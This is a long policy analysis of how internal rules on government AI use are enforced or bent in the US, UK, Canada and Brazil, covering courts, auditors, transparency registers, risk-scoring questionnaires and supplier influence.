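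The researchers mainly blame a lack of capacity. Agencies had too few technical staff and too little interest from senior leaders, and it was often unclear which agencies and systems the instructions covered. Fewer than 2% of new machine learning PhDs in 2020 went to work in government. If the researchers are right, a regulator with strong powers might only document the failures of offices that could not have complied. That is a good argument for including funding in the statute, since an understaffed office will usually do its main work before it writes an AI plan.

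### Public bodies under a real regulator

Environmental law provides evidence of how governments respond to a statute enforced through inspections and fines. Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, compared public and private facilities that do the same work under the same rules. They studied about 4,100 power plants and hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. The Environmental Protection Agency and the states enforce both laws.

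The table gives the differences that remained after their statistical models adjusted for factors such as the facility's size and past violations, local poverty and unemployment, and the state and year.

| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones |
|---|---|
| Breaking clean air rules | 9% more likely |
| High-priority clean air violations | 20% more likely |
| Drinking water violations affecting health | 14% more |
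| Failures to test water or report results | 29% more |
| Any punitive measure after a clean air violation | 1% less likely (not statistically significant) |
| A fine after a clean air violation | 20% less likely |
| Formal action after a drinking water violation | 3% less likely (not statistically significant) |

The gap in testing and reporting is the most relevant to AI. A utility cannot always control the quality of its river, but its managers decide whether staff take samples on time and publish the results. Producing logs, impact assessments and inventories is the same kind of duty, which public managers seem to neglect more readily than private ones do.

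Konisky and Teodoro explain the pattern by the incentives of regulated bodies and their regulators. A private utility can often pass the cost of new equipment on to its customers, whereas a public manager needs politicians to approve higher charges or a larger budget. Fines also deter public managers less, because taxpayers or customers ultimately pay them, and no regulator will close a town's only waterworks. A public body may also have allies in the legislature. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of disputes over whether its Tellico Dam complied with environmental law, and then obtained an exemption from Congress. Regulators punish other public bodies less often because doing so is more trouble and less likely to succeed.

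The study did not test these explanations directly, and the gap could partly reflect differences that the models missed. When the researchers included all large air polluters, not just power plants and hospitals, public facilities still did worse, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. Most of the public facilities belonged to local governments. A national ministry might be even harder to discipline because it has more political weight than a small town's water department.

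The percentages also make the problem look bigger than it is. Only about 11% of the power plants and hospitals were out of compliance, so a 9% increase in clean air violations is about one percentage point. The gap in fines is about five points. Public power plants and hospitals therefore followed the general clean air rules nearly as often as private ones, at least according to the recorded figures.

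That is a far better record than the US government's on its AI duties. Researchers could confirm that it had carried out about a quarter of them. The two figures measure different things, and agencies may have carried out many of the unconfirmed duties without publishing the evidence. Regulators can also miss pollution. But both sets of duties had the force of law, and one obvious difference is that power plant operators expect an inspector. When OMB and OPM missed the deadlines in the AI in Government Act, nobody had the job of making them comply.

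A legislature that copied OMB's minimum practices into a statute would therefore make them harder to repeal, but this evidence suggests agencies would not follow them much better. The legislature would probably gain more by giving an outside body the power to demand an agency's paperwork, inspect the system and switch it off. Against a public body, an order to stop is likely to work better than a fine, because a fine only moves public money between accounts, while an order takes the software away from the managers who wanted it. The EU's regulators will have that power over the welfare office's software from December 2027, if their governments have set them up by then.

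## Who can make an institution keep a rule it wrote for itself?

Few public bodies yet face a regulator that can switch off their AI systems, so for now only an institution's superiors, the courts, auditors and the public might hold it to its own rules. Superiors can order almost anything but may be unwilling to act. Courts can overturn a decision, but only if someone it harmed brings a case. Auditors and the public can expose a breach but cannot end it.

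### Superiors

A superior can tell a subordinate to switch off a tool, discipline her if she refuses, and cut her budget. OMB's memoranda carry this kind of authority. Perkins Coie's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, a law firm's note, notes that they bind executive agencies even though OMB describes them as guidance. Managers at every level depend on such documents. *Agency Control and Internally Binding Norms*, a study of guidance at three US agencies, argues that guidance has to bind staff to some extent, or managers could not use it to supervise the front line.

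However, nobody outside the hierarchy can make a superior act, and a superior can choose to overlook a breach. OMB gave the largest agencies until early July 2025 to convene an AI governance board. The Small Business Administration (SBA) had still not convened one in September 2026, and its inspector general said so publicly. Brazil's national AI committee is weaker still, because its monitoring is not disciplinary under Article 40 of Resolution 615.

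The British government enforces its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) through spending approval. The standard is a template on which public bodies describe their algorithmic tools for publication. *Government Departments* (Murray, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, explains that the standard is a policy mandate, not a legislative requirement. A team that wants a budget for a tool within the standard's scope must commit to publishing a record before it receives the funds.

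This is a good place for a check, because the team wants something from the centre and nobody has to prove a breach. But the team only has to promise a record, so someone still has to make sure it produces one after it has the money. The check may also miss tools that need no new budget, such as an AI feature that a supplier adds to software the department already pays for.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which is in charge of the standard, is also not really a superior, because it is one department among many and cannot give orders to the Home Office. The Public Accounts Committee, which examines public spending for the House of Commons, said in *Use of AI in Government* (2025) that it was "seriously concerned" about whether DSIT had enough leverage to drive change across the public sector. The committee suggested placing a senior officer from the Government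 Digital Service, DSIT's digital arm, in every department. DSIT told the committee that it needed to strengthen the "stick" of central controls.

### What an American court can order

Under the Accardi principle, US courts can overturn an agency's decision if the agency broke its own rules in making it. The principle is named after Joseph Accardi, who had entered the country from Canada in 1932 without inspection and did not deny that the government could deport him. He asked it to suspend the deportation, which the statute left to the Attorney General's discretion. The Attorney General had delegated that discretion by regulation to the Board of Immigration Appeals, whose members he appointed and could dismiss. In October 1952, before the board had ruled, the Attorney General announced that he planned to deport "unsavory characters". Accardi alleged that the Attorney General had also circulated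 a confidential list of a hundred names to the board, including Accardi's.

In *United States ex rel. Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Accardi by five votes to four. The majority held that the Attorney General could not bypass the board or dictate its decision as long as the regulations remained in force. The dissenters replied that the board was part of the Attorney General's own office, and that suspending a deportation was an act of grace, like a pardon, to which nobody has a legal right.

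The dissenters' objection applies to many internal rules on AI. If an official may refuse a request for almost any reason, it seems odd that she loses some of that freedom by writing down a procedure. The majority answered that the Attorney General had limited himself by issuing the regulation. He could change it openly, but until he did, he had to follow it.

Accardi's victory gave him only a chance to prove his allegation and, if he succeeded, a new hearing before the board. He failed to prove it, because a district court found that the board's members had decided the case for themselves. The U.S. Supreme Court let that finding stand in *Shaughnessy v. United States ex rel. Accardi* (1955). A court that enforces an agency's procedure does not normally decide what the agency should have concluded.

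The Court later narrowed the principle. Magill describes a 1970 decision that lets agencies relax procedural rules meant only for the orderly conduct of business, unless doing so substantially prejudices someone. In a 1979 decision, the Court added that agencies must follow their own rules only where the rules affect individuals' rights. Much of an AI policy is internal procedure of this kind. A duty to appoint an AI officer or hold board meetings probably protects no particular person, but a promise that a human will review every refusal plainly does.

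A rule's legal rank also matters, but a low-ranking rule can still be enforceable. In *Massachusetts Fair Share v. Law Enforcement Assistance Administration* (1985), the federal appeals court in Washington said that an agency's duty to follow its own rules extends beyond formal regulations. It cited a Supreme Court case about a procedure that an agency had never published in the official gazette.

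Agencies often try to prevent such claims by writing that a document creates no enforceable rights, as OMB does in a footnote to M-25-21. These disclaimers do not always work. Midpage's summary of *Damus v. Nielsen* describes a suit by asylum seekers who said that immigration officials were ignoring their own directive on releasing people from detention. The government replied that the directive was internal and carried a disclaimer, but in 2018 the court ordered officials to follow it while the case continued. But judges have regularly refused to let defendants enforce the federal prosecutors' manual, which has a similar disclaimer, so including one improves an agency's chances but does not guarantee that it will win.

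People also often cannot challenge a policy statement until the agency acts on it, and lower courts disagree about when they can (Congressional Research Service, 2016). A charity that notices from an agency's inventory that an impact assessment is missing will therefore usually have to wait until the agency makes a decision that harms someone. That person may never learn that the agency used AI, because OMB no longer requires agencies to tell people.

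According to Mastrodimos (2023), a note in the Stanford Law Review, most courts have enforced deadlines that agencies set for themselves in regulations, relying on *Accardi*. Mastrodimos argues that the Supreme Court's precedents do not support that reasoning and proposes a different legal basis for the same result. Either way, someone suing to enforce a deadline is in a much stronger position if it was set in a regulation rather than a memorandum. Anyone who sued over OMB's April 2026 deadline would first have had to show that the memorandum setting it was enforceable at all.

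Self-issued rules can also let courts review decisions they would otherwise leave alone. In Magill's example, a group wanted the Interior Department to recognise it as an Indian tribe. The judge wrote that recognition would normally be a political question that courts could not review, but that they could review it here because the department had issued criteria for its officials to apply. An agency that writes precise rules about AI in a discretionary programme may likewise give people new grounds to sue.

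### One refused claim, three sources of law

Suppose a flood destroys a woman's house and she applies for federal housing aid. Software rates her claim as probably ineligible, and the caseworker, who nearly always follows the rating, refuses it. The tool is high-impact, but the agency never completed an impact assessment and recorded no waiver, as she learns from its public inventory. She can appeal on the ground that she qualifies for aid, and if the agency still refuses, a court can review its final decision. How much the missing assessment helps her case depends on where the agency's duty to complete it comes from.

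If the duty is only in M-25-21, her lawyer will stress that agencies "must complete" an assessment before they deploy the tool, and will argue that OMB wrote this rule to protect people like her. The agency will reply that OMB addressed the memorandum to agency heads and said in a footnote that it creates no rights for the public. The agency may add that the tool was never high-impact because the caseworker made the real decision.

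A judge could decide either way, but the footnote makes the agency more likely to win. The woman still has a second, weaker argument. Magill notes that even where *Accardi* does not apply, an agency may have to explain why it departed from its own policy, and a court can reject the explanation as arbitrary. An agency that had not got round to following its policy would have a poor explanation.

Her case is stronger if the agency has put the same duty into a regulation with the force of law. *Accardi* then generally applies, and a disclaimer in an OMB memorandum is irrelevant. The agency's best remaining defence is that the assessment is an internal formality and that skipping it did not substantially harm her. If she wins, the court will probably cancel the refusal and send her claim back to the agency. The agency can then refuse her again after completing the assessment or asking a caseworker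 to decide without the software. It can also repeal the regulation before the next flood, if it can give a court good reasons.

If Congress has put the duty in a statute, the agency cannot repeal it. Her lawyer also no longer needs *Accardi*, because the Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to set aside agency decisions that break the law. But the act also requires courts to consider whether an error did any harm, so the agency has much the same defence as before. Her likely remedy is still a new decision, unless Congress has specified something better, such as a right to have a person decide the claim from the beginning.

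The defence that the breach did no harm is strong in all three situations. The agency can argue that an assessment would have changed nothing, because the independent reviewer could not have stopped the launch. The woman would have to show that a reviewer would have spotted the flaw that led to her refusal and that the agency would have fixed it, and she is unlikely to have that evidence.

Whoever writes the rule could solve much of this problem by changing its wording. A rule that agencies must assess tools before deployment covers a stage that ended long before the claimant applied. If the rule instead said that no official may refuse a claim on the basis of an unassessed tool, the agency would break it each time it used such a tool to refuse someone, and the breach would be part of her own case. This change could matter as much to her as moving the duty from a regulation to a statute.

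### Promises and habits in England and Germany

English courts focus on fairness to the person who relied on the institution. Under the doctrine of legitimate expectation, a public body that has made a clear promise may have to keep it. In the leading case, a health authority had promised Pamela Coughlan, a severely disabled woman, a home for life in a particular facility. The authority later decided to close it, and in 1999 the Court of Appeal held that breaking the promise would be so unfair as to amount to an abuse of power. The court protected the home itself, which is more than the new hearing Accardi could hope for.

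A general policy on AI is rarely that personal, so an English claimant in the flood case would probably do better with the related principle that a public body must follow its published policy unless it has a good reason not to. The Supreme Court applied this principle in 2011 in the case of Walumba Lumba, a foreign prisoner. The Home Office's published policy favoured releasing people like him at the end of their sentences, but officials were secretly applying a different policy and detaining nearly all of them. The court held that his detention was unlawful but awarded him only £1, because officials could lawfully have detained him under the published policy. The claimant in the flood case could face the same difficulty, since the department may say that it would have refused her even without the software.

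A German authority's internal guidelines normally bind only its own officials, but the constitution guarantees everyone equal treatment, so courts look at what the authority has done in similar cases. If a welfare office has regularly applied a guideline, it must treat the next comparable claimant the same way unless it has an objective reason not to. Lawyers call this the self-binding of the administration. The office can still change its practice for the future, and nobody can demand that it continue an unlawful practice.

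A claimant has a strong case if the office assessed every AI tool except the one it used on her, but the principle gives her little help if the office has never assessed any tool, because it has then treated everyone the same. The German approach therefore works well against exceptions but poorly against general neglect, which the Brazilian and American records suggest is the more common failure.

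In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police*, the English Court of Appeal considered whether an internal rule was good enough to count as law. The police had used live face recognition to scan crowds in Cardiff and compare faces with a watchlist. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who had been near two of these operations in 2017 and 2018, said they breached his right to private life. The European Convention on Human Rights allows the state to interfere with that right only "in accordance with the law". No statute dealt specifically with the technology, so the force relied on general law, a national code on surveillance cameras and its own policies.

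The judges accepted in August 2020 that local policies could form part of the necessary law. But these policies left too much to individual officers, who could decide whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. The court also found that the force's data protection assessment was flawed and that the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. It declared the force's use of the technology unlawful but did not ban it, so the force could start again once it had written tighter policies and done the missing checks.

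South Wales Police lost *Bridges* partly because its rules were too vague, so the ruling gives British institutions a reason to write precise ones. The American agencies that Metzger and Stack describe have reason to keep their rules general. But *Bridges* helps only where AI interferes with a protected right. A court clerk's tool for sorting files would probably not raise the issue, even if the court's policy were vague.

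### Auditors

The woman in the flood case was lucky that the agency had listed its tool. Outsiders can't sue over a system they have never heard of, and an auditor may be the only person outside the programme who can find it.

FedScoop reports that in a September 2026 advisory, the SBA's inspector general credited the agency with "initial steps" towards OMB's requirements. But the SBA had no complete AI strategy, no policy on generative AI and no process for identifying high-impact uses, and it had not convened its governance board. Under OMB's timetable, the board was by then more than a year late, the strategy about a year late and the generative AI policy about nine months late. Managers said they had concentrated on infrastructure, cloud computing and network reliability to prepare for more advanced tools.

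The pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans, which the inspector general considered high-impact and managers did not, was also missing from the SBA's AI inventory. In January the SBA signed a $300,000 contract with the data company Palantir for what contracting documents called a fraud prevention pilot. In July it said it was expanding its work with Palantir on pandemic loan fraud.

Managers might have had a better argument under M-25-21's exemption for certified pilots. But an agency that relies on this exemption must keep the pilot small and still list it in the inventory.

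The advisory made six recommendations. It asked the SBA to:

- finish the governance board's charter and bring its members together
- publish the AI strategy and compliance plan
- set up a process for updating its policies on IT, data, privacy and cybersecurity
- write a generative AI policy with safeguards
- collect all its AI uses and update the inventory at least once a year
- develop a better process for identifying high-impact uses

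The SBA agreed to all six recommendations, and FedScoop describes them as "resolved", which in audit language means that the two sides have agreed on what to do. The inspector general will close each one only when managers supply evidence that they have done it. The agreement also doesn't settle how the agency should classify the fraud pilot. If managers adopt the better classification process and again conclude that the pilot is not high-impact, the inspector general can disagree again in another report.

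Auditors lack the power to give orders so that they can stay independent. American law lets inspectors general see an agency's records and report to Congress, but it bars agencies from making them responsible for running programmes. An inspector general who had classified the pilot or switched it off would later have to audit her own decision. Because inspectors general cannot give such orders, they need someone else to act on their findings, such as the agency's head, OMB, Congress or a court.

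Outside requirements did not make the Small Business Administration (SBA) disclose its AI use on time. MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* reports that the agency published no AI inventory from 2021 to 2024, although the White House required one and, in the last two of those years, a statute did too. Its first inventory, published two months late in March 2026, listed seven uses, none close to full implementation. In May, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) recommended that the SBA establish policies and procedures for meeting the reporting requirements. Later that month, a House committee responded to the missed reporting by advancing a bill that would add another statutory duty, an annual report on the agency's AI.

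The audit is still useful. The inspector general's account of the unlisted pilot is now public, and a borrower the software wrongly flagged could use it in an appeal. It is also much harder to satisfy an auditor with a well-completed form, because the auditor can ask to see the tool.

### The public

Members of the public cannot give an institution orders. They can complain, publicise a breach, vote and sometimes sue, but only if they know what the institution is doing. In August 2020 the British government abandoned an algorithm for estimating school exam grades within days of publishing the results. Thousands of pupils had received their grades on the same morning and knew that an algorithm had produced them. A person who receives a single refusal letter has no such group to support her and may not know that software was involved.

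The ATRS is meant to supply some of that knowledge. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, says that the government first published the standard in November 2021 and that it became mandatory for central government in 2025. But Murray (2025) says in *Public Sector*, another ministerial answer, that departments and arm's-length bodies, which carry out public functions at some distance from ministers, have had to comply since February 2024. According to Clark (2025), in *Public Sector*, the duty covers tools that significantly influence public decisions or deal directly with the public. Arm's-length bodies have to comply only if they provide public services or deal directly with the public.

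Computer Weekly reports that only eight of 32 organisations surveyed by the National Audit Office (NAO), the public spending auditor, said they always or usually complied with the standard. The standard was still becoming compulsory at the time, so the result mostly shows how little it had achieved while voluntary.

| Date | Published records | Source |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 7 | Computer Weekly |
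| January 2025 | 33 | Public Accounts Committee |
| July 2025 | More than 70 | Clark |
| November 2025 | "Over 36" | Murray |
| April 2026 | 125 | *Designing transparency for government AI* |

The November answer was about transparency, so even a small error in it matters. Its figure is probably out of date, since a minister had given Parliament a number about twice as large four months earlier.

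Commenting on the 33 records, the Public Accounts Committee said in March 2025 that slow progress on transparency was jeopardising public trust. It asked DSIT to report back within six months on how well departments were complying. DSIT's officials agreed that departments should publish more. The committee can call officials to give evidence in public and ask for a written account, which is more than an ordinary citizen can do, but it cannot order a department to publish a record.

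The count nearly quadrupled in the fifteen months after January 2025. Parliamentary criticism may have helped, but so may the spending rule and a government commitment to publish a record by the end of 2025 for every in-scope tool that departments had identified as of March. *Designing transparency for government AI* says the government met that commitment. The commitment did not cover tools that departments had failed to identify, or arm's-length bodies, which run many of the services people deal with.

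Nobody can say what share of the British government's tools the 125 records represent. In February 2026 Murray told Parliament that no single reporting mechanism counts every AI tool in use across government, so when a tool has no record, outsiders can't tell whether it was left out or doesn't exist. Brazil's council, by contrast, could compare the projects that courts had registered with those they reported in a survey, and found that about two thirds were missing from the register.

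The usefulness of even a complete register would depend on what departments write in it. Suppliers have to provide enough information for a record, but Murray's 2025 answer also mentions exemptions for commercially sensitive material. Australian agencies have had to publish statements about their AI since February 2025. The ADM+S Centre's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) describes a study which found that many of these statements were hard to find or contained little meaningful information.

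A British citizen who believes that a department is hiding a tool could also go to court. Because the government has published the standard and calls it mandatory, she could ask the court to hold the department to its own policy unless it has a good reason for departing from it. She would have to show that she has enough of an interest in the matter, that the tool exists, and that the standard covers it. The record that the department failed to publish would have been the easiest way to prove the last two points.

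## Can the institution, its leaders or its suppliers bend the rule?

Superiors, courts and auditors look for breaches, so an institution can avoid trouble by bending the rule until its conduct complies. Its officials can classify their own systems as harmless, its political leaders can rewrite the rule to suit their aims, and its suppliers can influence what it buys and on what terms. All three are types of capture. A lenient classification usually leaves a form that outsiders can examine, but a supplier's influence may leave no record.

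### How Canada scores a system

Canada has tried to limit officials' discretion over classification by basing it on a calculation. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government administration, issued the Directive on Automated Decision-Making without a vote in Parliament. Under the directive, in force since 2019, a federal department must complete an online questionnaire before it starts using software that makes or supports a decision about someone.

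The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* measures risk with 65 questions worth up to 169 points, most of them for the data the system uses (55 points) and its effects on people (52). Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department has done to manage those risks. The raw score is the risk points as a percentage of the maximum, and the final score puts the system in one of four levels. The table lists the levels with some of the duties from the 2023 text of the Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

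| Level | Score | Who makes the final decision | Who approves the launch | Outside experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (little or no impact) | 0–25% | The system may | No special approval | None |
| II (moderate) | 26–50% | The system may | No special approval | At least one |
| III (high) | 51–75% | A human must | The department's deputy head | At least one |
| IV (very high) | 76–100% | A human must | The Treasury Board | At least two |

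Suppose a department builds software to decide applications for a retraining grant, and the department's answers produce a raw score of 54%. That is level III, so a person would have to make every final decision, and the deputy head, the department's most senior official, would have to approve the launch. But if the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, the scoring tool deducts 15% of the raw score, which lowers it to 45.9% (54 × 0.85), or level II. The software may then refuse applicants without human involvement, and the deputy head no longer has to approve the launch.

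The deduction is all or nothing, and a department needs 62 of the 77 mitigation points to get it. Questions about consultation account for only ten of the points, so a department could in principle reach 62 without having consulted anyone. With the deduction, a raw score of 51% to 58% can fall from level III to level II, and one of 76% to 88% can fall from level IV to level III.

The safeguards that earn the deduction are different from the ones it removes. A privacy assessment and a good audit trail do not put a person back into the decision. The deduction still has a sensible purpose, because a department that tests its data for bias and lets people appeal probably does run a safer system, and the prospect of a lower score may encourage others to do the same. The Treasury Board could keep this incentive by letting strong mitigation reduce the paperwork, while basing the requirement for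 a human decision on the raw score.

A department can also get a lower risk score by not knowing the answer to a question, because it must then choose the option worth the fewest points. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since the department gets no credit for safeguards it can't confirm. But on risk questions, a department that never asked how a supplier collected its data may score lower than one that asked and received a worrying answer.

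### Who checks the answers

The assistant deputy minister whose programme will use the software is normally responsible for the questionnaire. At level II and above, outside experts then review it. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* tells reviewers to check the answers against the available evidence and confirm the level. If they find discrepancies that call for a new assessment, they should stop the review until the department resolves them. The department must publish the review, or a summary, before launch, which gives a Canadian reviewer somewhat more leverage than an American one, whose comments go into the agency's file.

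But the department chooses the reviewer and may pay for the work. The guide treats payment, previous involvement in the project and institutional ties as possible conflicts of interest. It recommends experts from outside the department and warns against departments reviewing each other's systems. The report goes to the same assistant deputy minister, who considers it before the launch.

A larger weakness is that the need for a review depends on the score the reviewer is supposed to check. A system with a raw score of 28% and strong mitigation answers ends up at 23.8%, which puts it at level I, where the directive requires no reviewer. An overgenerous answer is therefore least likely to be caught when it lowers a system to level I.

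The Treasury Board's secretariat oversees compliance, but Kaye (2024) reports in *AI Governance on the Ground* that departments did not have to work with the secretariat's team on their assessments. The team's director thought the assessments were more robust when they did. When Kaye wrote, departments had published 22 assessments, nearly half of them from the immigration department.

Outsiders can't easily judge whether that department's systems are rated at the right level. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *CIMM* (2023), a reply to a parliamentary question, lists one system for applications from spouses and partners and another that sorts visitor visa applications. Both are rated level II, which is meant for moderate, short-term and probably reversible effects. A couple whose application is refused might disagree with that description. The rating could still be right if, for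 example, the software only speeds up easy approvals and leaves every possible refusal to an officer.

Outsiders can at least test a Canadian department's reasoning, because the scoring rules are public and departments must publish their results. In the US, when an agency decides that a tool is not high-impact, the public may see only the label. Kaye describes how Canadian immigration lawyers studied the published assessment of a tool that sorts applications for youth work permits. The department had attached an analysis of the tool's effects on different groups, which it rarely released. The lawyers learned from it that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how the tool categorised applicants. That information is useful to a lawyer whether or not the department gave the tool the correct impact level.

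Canada's newer public register of AI systems is less helpful on this point. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, from 42 federal departments and agencies, and found that they emphasise technical capabilities and efficiency but leave out much about staff discretion, training and how staff deal with uncertain results. The paper calls this "visibility without contestability". For example, an entry might accurately describe a tool that ranks files without showing whether staff ever depart from the ranking, which determines how much power the tool has. The study examined the register and did not audit the systems, so its findings do not show that staff lack discretion or training.

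### American hiring software

The US test of "a principal basis" doesn't use points, which leaves more room for interpretation. The Energy Department and the EPA used that latitude when they relabelled systems around the April 2026 deadline. Hiring is on OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact, but on 27 August the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) offered an interpretation that every agency could use. FedScoop reports that OPM concluded AI is usually not high-impact when agencies use it to write job announcements, evaluate applicants, review files before an offer or analyse hiring data.

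OPM argues that an AI's output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official "independently reviews supporting data, evaluates the decisional logic" and then adopts the result. OPM added that human oversight does not automatically exempt a tool, because the official's own review has to justify the decision. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, said the memo was meant for "overly cautious" agencies that treated any use of AI in hiring as high-impact. He is surely right about job announcements, since a badly written advertisement is easy to spot and correct.

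OPM's condition is harder to meet when software evaluates applicants. Suppose software ranks 400 candidates and recommends 20 for interview. To meet the condition, the recruiter would also have to review the evidence on the other 380. The software would then save her little time, but if she reads only the 20 recommended files, the ranking is the only basis for rejecting everyone else. The agency classifies the tool in advance and has a strong incentive to assume that she will review all the evidence.

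Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that the memo was generally a positive step because it gives agencies clear instructions. His main worry was also about applicants. A tool that summarises and recommends candidates will probably strongly influence who gets the job, yet under OPM's reading it would usually not need testing, impact assessment or monitoring.

OPM also has an interest in the answer. It runs the government's main hiring platforms and told agencies that it would keep adding features to them. OPM did not write OMB's rule, but a narrow reading of it makes OPM's own products easier to use. This does not show that OPM reached its conclusion for that reason. A central reading also lets critics find and dispute the reasoning, which before August they would have had to piece together from hundreds of inventory entries.

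In Canada, the recruiter's software would be harder to exempt. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive covers a system if it makes or supports an administrative decision. The government's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* gives hiring someone into the public service as an example of such a decision. The department would have to complete the questionnaire even if a recruiter read every file. The software might then score low and receive less scrutiny, but it would still receive some.

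### Who votes in Brazil

In Brazil, courts rate their own AI tools, but the national committee can overrule them, so its independence matters. As first adopted, Article 15 of the National Council of Justice's *Resolution No. 615/2025* (2025) gives votes on the committee only to the council's own members and staff, judges, and representatives of the judicial training schools. The bar association, the prosecutors, the public defenders and civil society each have two representatives, who may speak but not vote.

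The CNJ's president appoints everyone on the committee, including the outsiders. He may ask the bar or another body for nominations, but he makes the final choice, as long as each category keeps its seats. One of the council's own members chairs the committee, breaks ties and can act alone in an emergency, subject to the committee's later approval. The full council can change any of the committee's decisions.

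Lawyers and prosecutors are denied votes for a good reason, which is that they argue cases before the judges whose tools the committee oversees. A prosecutor with a vote could help choose the software that judges use to weigh her evidence. Public defenders have the same conflict. The argument is much weaker for the civil society representatives, whom the resolution expects to know about AI or human rights and who need not have any cases before the courts.

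Judges would outvote the outsiders on the committee, but the outsiders have other powers to compensate. For example, the bar and prosecutors can see impact assessments and petition for audits. Article 12 also gives the bar, prosecutors, defenders and government lawyers access to audit and monitoring reports, and to the settings of AI systems throughout the systems' life. For a lawyer who suspects that a court's tool treats her clients unfairly, those settings could be more useful than a vote on the committee.

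These rights depend on the documents behind them, though, and courts reported only two impact assessments in the CNJ's survey. Audit requests also go to the committee, on which the requester cannot vote. Anyone with a reasoned case can ask the committee to raise a tool's risk rating. The committee must publish a technical report if it raises the rating, but the resolution does not require one if it refuses. Requiring a report for refusals would be a modest reform that kept the judges' majority and gave the bar something to challenge in public.

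### Leaders who rewrite the rule

Political leaders can often change the text of a rule, so they have less need to argue about how a system is classified. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) sets out amendments that officials proposed in November 2024. They would have deleted the section on the consequences of non-compliance and a duty to release source code the government owns. They would also have required a senior official to approve even level I and II systems, and made departments record complaints and the occasions when staff overrode the software. Some of these changes helped the departments and others restrained them, which looks more like ordinary revision than capture. The draft kept the human decision at levels III and IV, which *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) still describes as a requirement.

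OMB's memorandum M-26-04 of December 2025, which sets conditions for the language models that US agencies buy, has a clearer political aim. It carries out "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", an executive order that President Donald Trump signed in July 2025. The models must follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model answers factual questions truthfully and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means that it is nonpartisan and does not slant its answers in favour of what the order calls ideological dogmas. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example.

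The government argues that it is acting as a customer. An official who asks a chatbot for the history of a treaty needs an accurate answer and can't easily detect a slant the supplier has built in. Governments specify the qualities of everything else they buy, and the order leaves suppliers free to sell other models to other customers. An elected president is also entitled to set purchasing policy, and voters can judge him on it.

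The main objection is that politicians with views of their own set the test, and that the order names only an ideology they oppose. There is no agreed measure of neutrality, so a supplier that can't tell which answers might lose it a contract has reason to tune its model toward the opinions of whoever is in office. Because separate versions are expensive to maintain, this could also affect members of the public who use the same model. The principles can also conflict, because a truthful answer to a question on which the parties disagree will seem partisan to one of them. A later president could replace the named ideology with one from the other side, again without a vote in Congress.

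"Truth-seeking" is the easier principle to defend because agencies can test a model on questions with known answers. The best test of "ideological neutrality" would be whether OMB enforces it against models that favor the administration as well as those that favor its opponents. If an agency rejected a model because its answers flattered the administration, that would be strong evidence that the rule restrains both its authors and their opponents.

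Leaders may not need to rewrite a rule if they can neglect it. Department of Homeland Security agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and confirm their identity by checking their faces against a database. The department did not try to classify the app as harmless, and FedScoop describes it as one of the department's most controversial high-impact uses. The app was therefore subject to the April 2026 deadline, but the department published no updated inventory at the time, so outsiders could not check whether the app met the requirements.

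This is weak evidence of capture, because the department may have done the work without publishing it. But it shows that even when an institution classifies a tool honestly, the label only triggers the safeguards on paper. Someone must still be willing to stop agents from using a tool that a government's immigration policy partly relies on. A wrong match can also harm a person in the street within minutes, long before they can appeal.

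### Suppliers

Suppliers can influence an institution by making their products easy to adopt, even if its rules stay the same. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to US federal agencies for one dollar. The offers were lawful and openly announced, and they saved public money at first. But once thousands of officials have built their work around a product, the agency will find it harder to refuse a higher price or a less favourable contract. An official who writes an impact assessment at that stage is also judging a tool her colleagues already depend on.

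Brazil's courts face similar pressure, because many of them already use Google's Gemini or OpenAI's GPT. The national committee can limit or prohibit a commercial language model if its supplier breaks the conditions on matters such as data use, or if there is a well-founded risk that it will. Banning either of these models would disrupt the work of more than 20 courts, which gives the committee a reason to hesitate and the supplier bargaining power. The resolution also lets developers, courts and civil society comment before the committee sets its criteria for rating risk. Developers are worth consulting because they know how the systems work, but they also have a reason to oppose criteria that would put their products in the high-risk category, where courts cannot use private models at all.

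Canada's directive shows how an institution can protect itself from its suppliers. If a department uses proprietary software, the government must keep the right to test it and to let outside parties audit it when necessary. The department must also consult its lawyers before it buys a system, and the secretariat advises them to look out for trade secrets that could prevent testing. It makes sense to demand testing and audit rights while several companies are still competing for the contract, because a department has much less bargaining power once it depends on one of them.

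The protection is incomplete because a contracted vendor with relevant expertise may serve as the expert reviewer. The conflict-of-interest rules exclude a company that helped design the system, unless the department can resolve the conflict, but a consultancy might still be lenient with a department it hopes will hire it again. Departments may also publish only a summary of the review if intellectual property prevents full disclosure, so a supplier's claim to secrecy can limit what outsiders learn about the product.

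None of these arrangements proves that a supplier got an internal rule changed. Convincing proof would be a draft clause, a supplier's objection to it, and a final version in which the clause was missing or weaker. A memorandum or directive can go through several drafts inside a government office without leaving a public record of the drafts or any objections.

### Legislatures have lobbyists too

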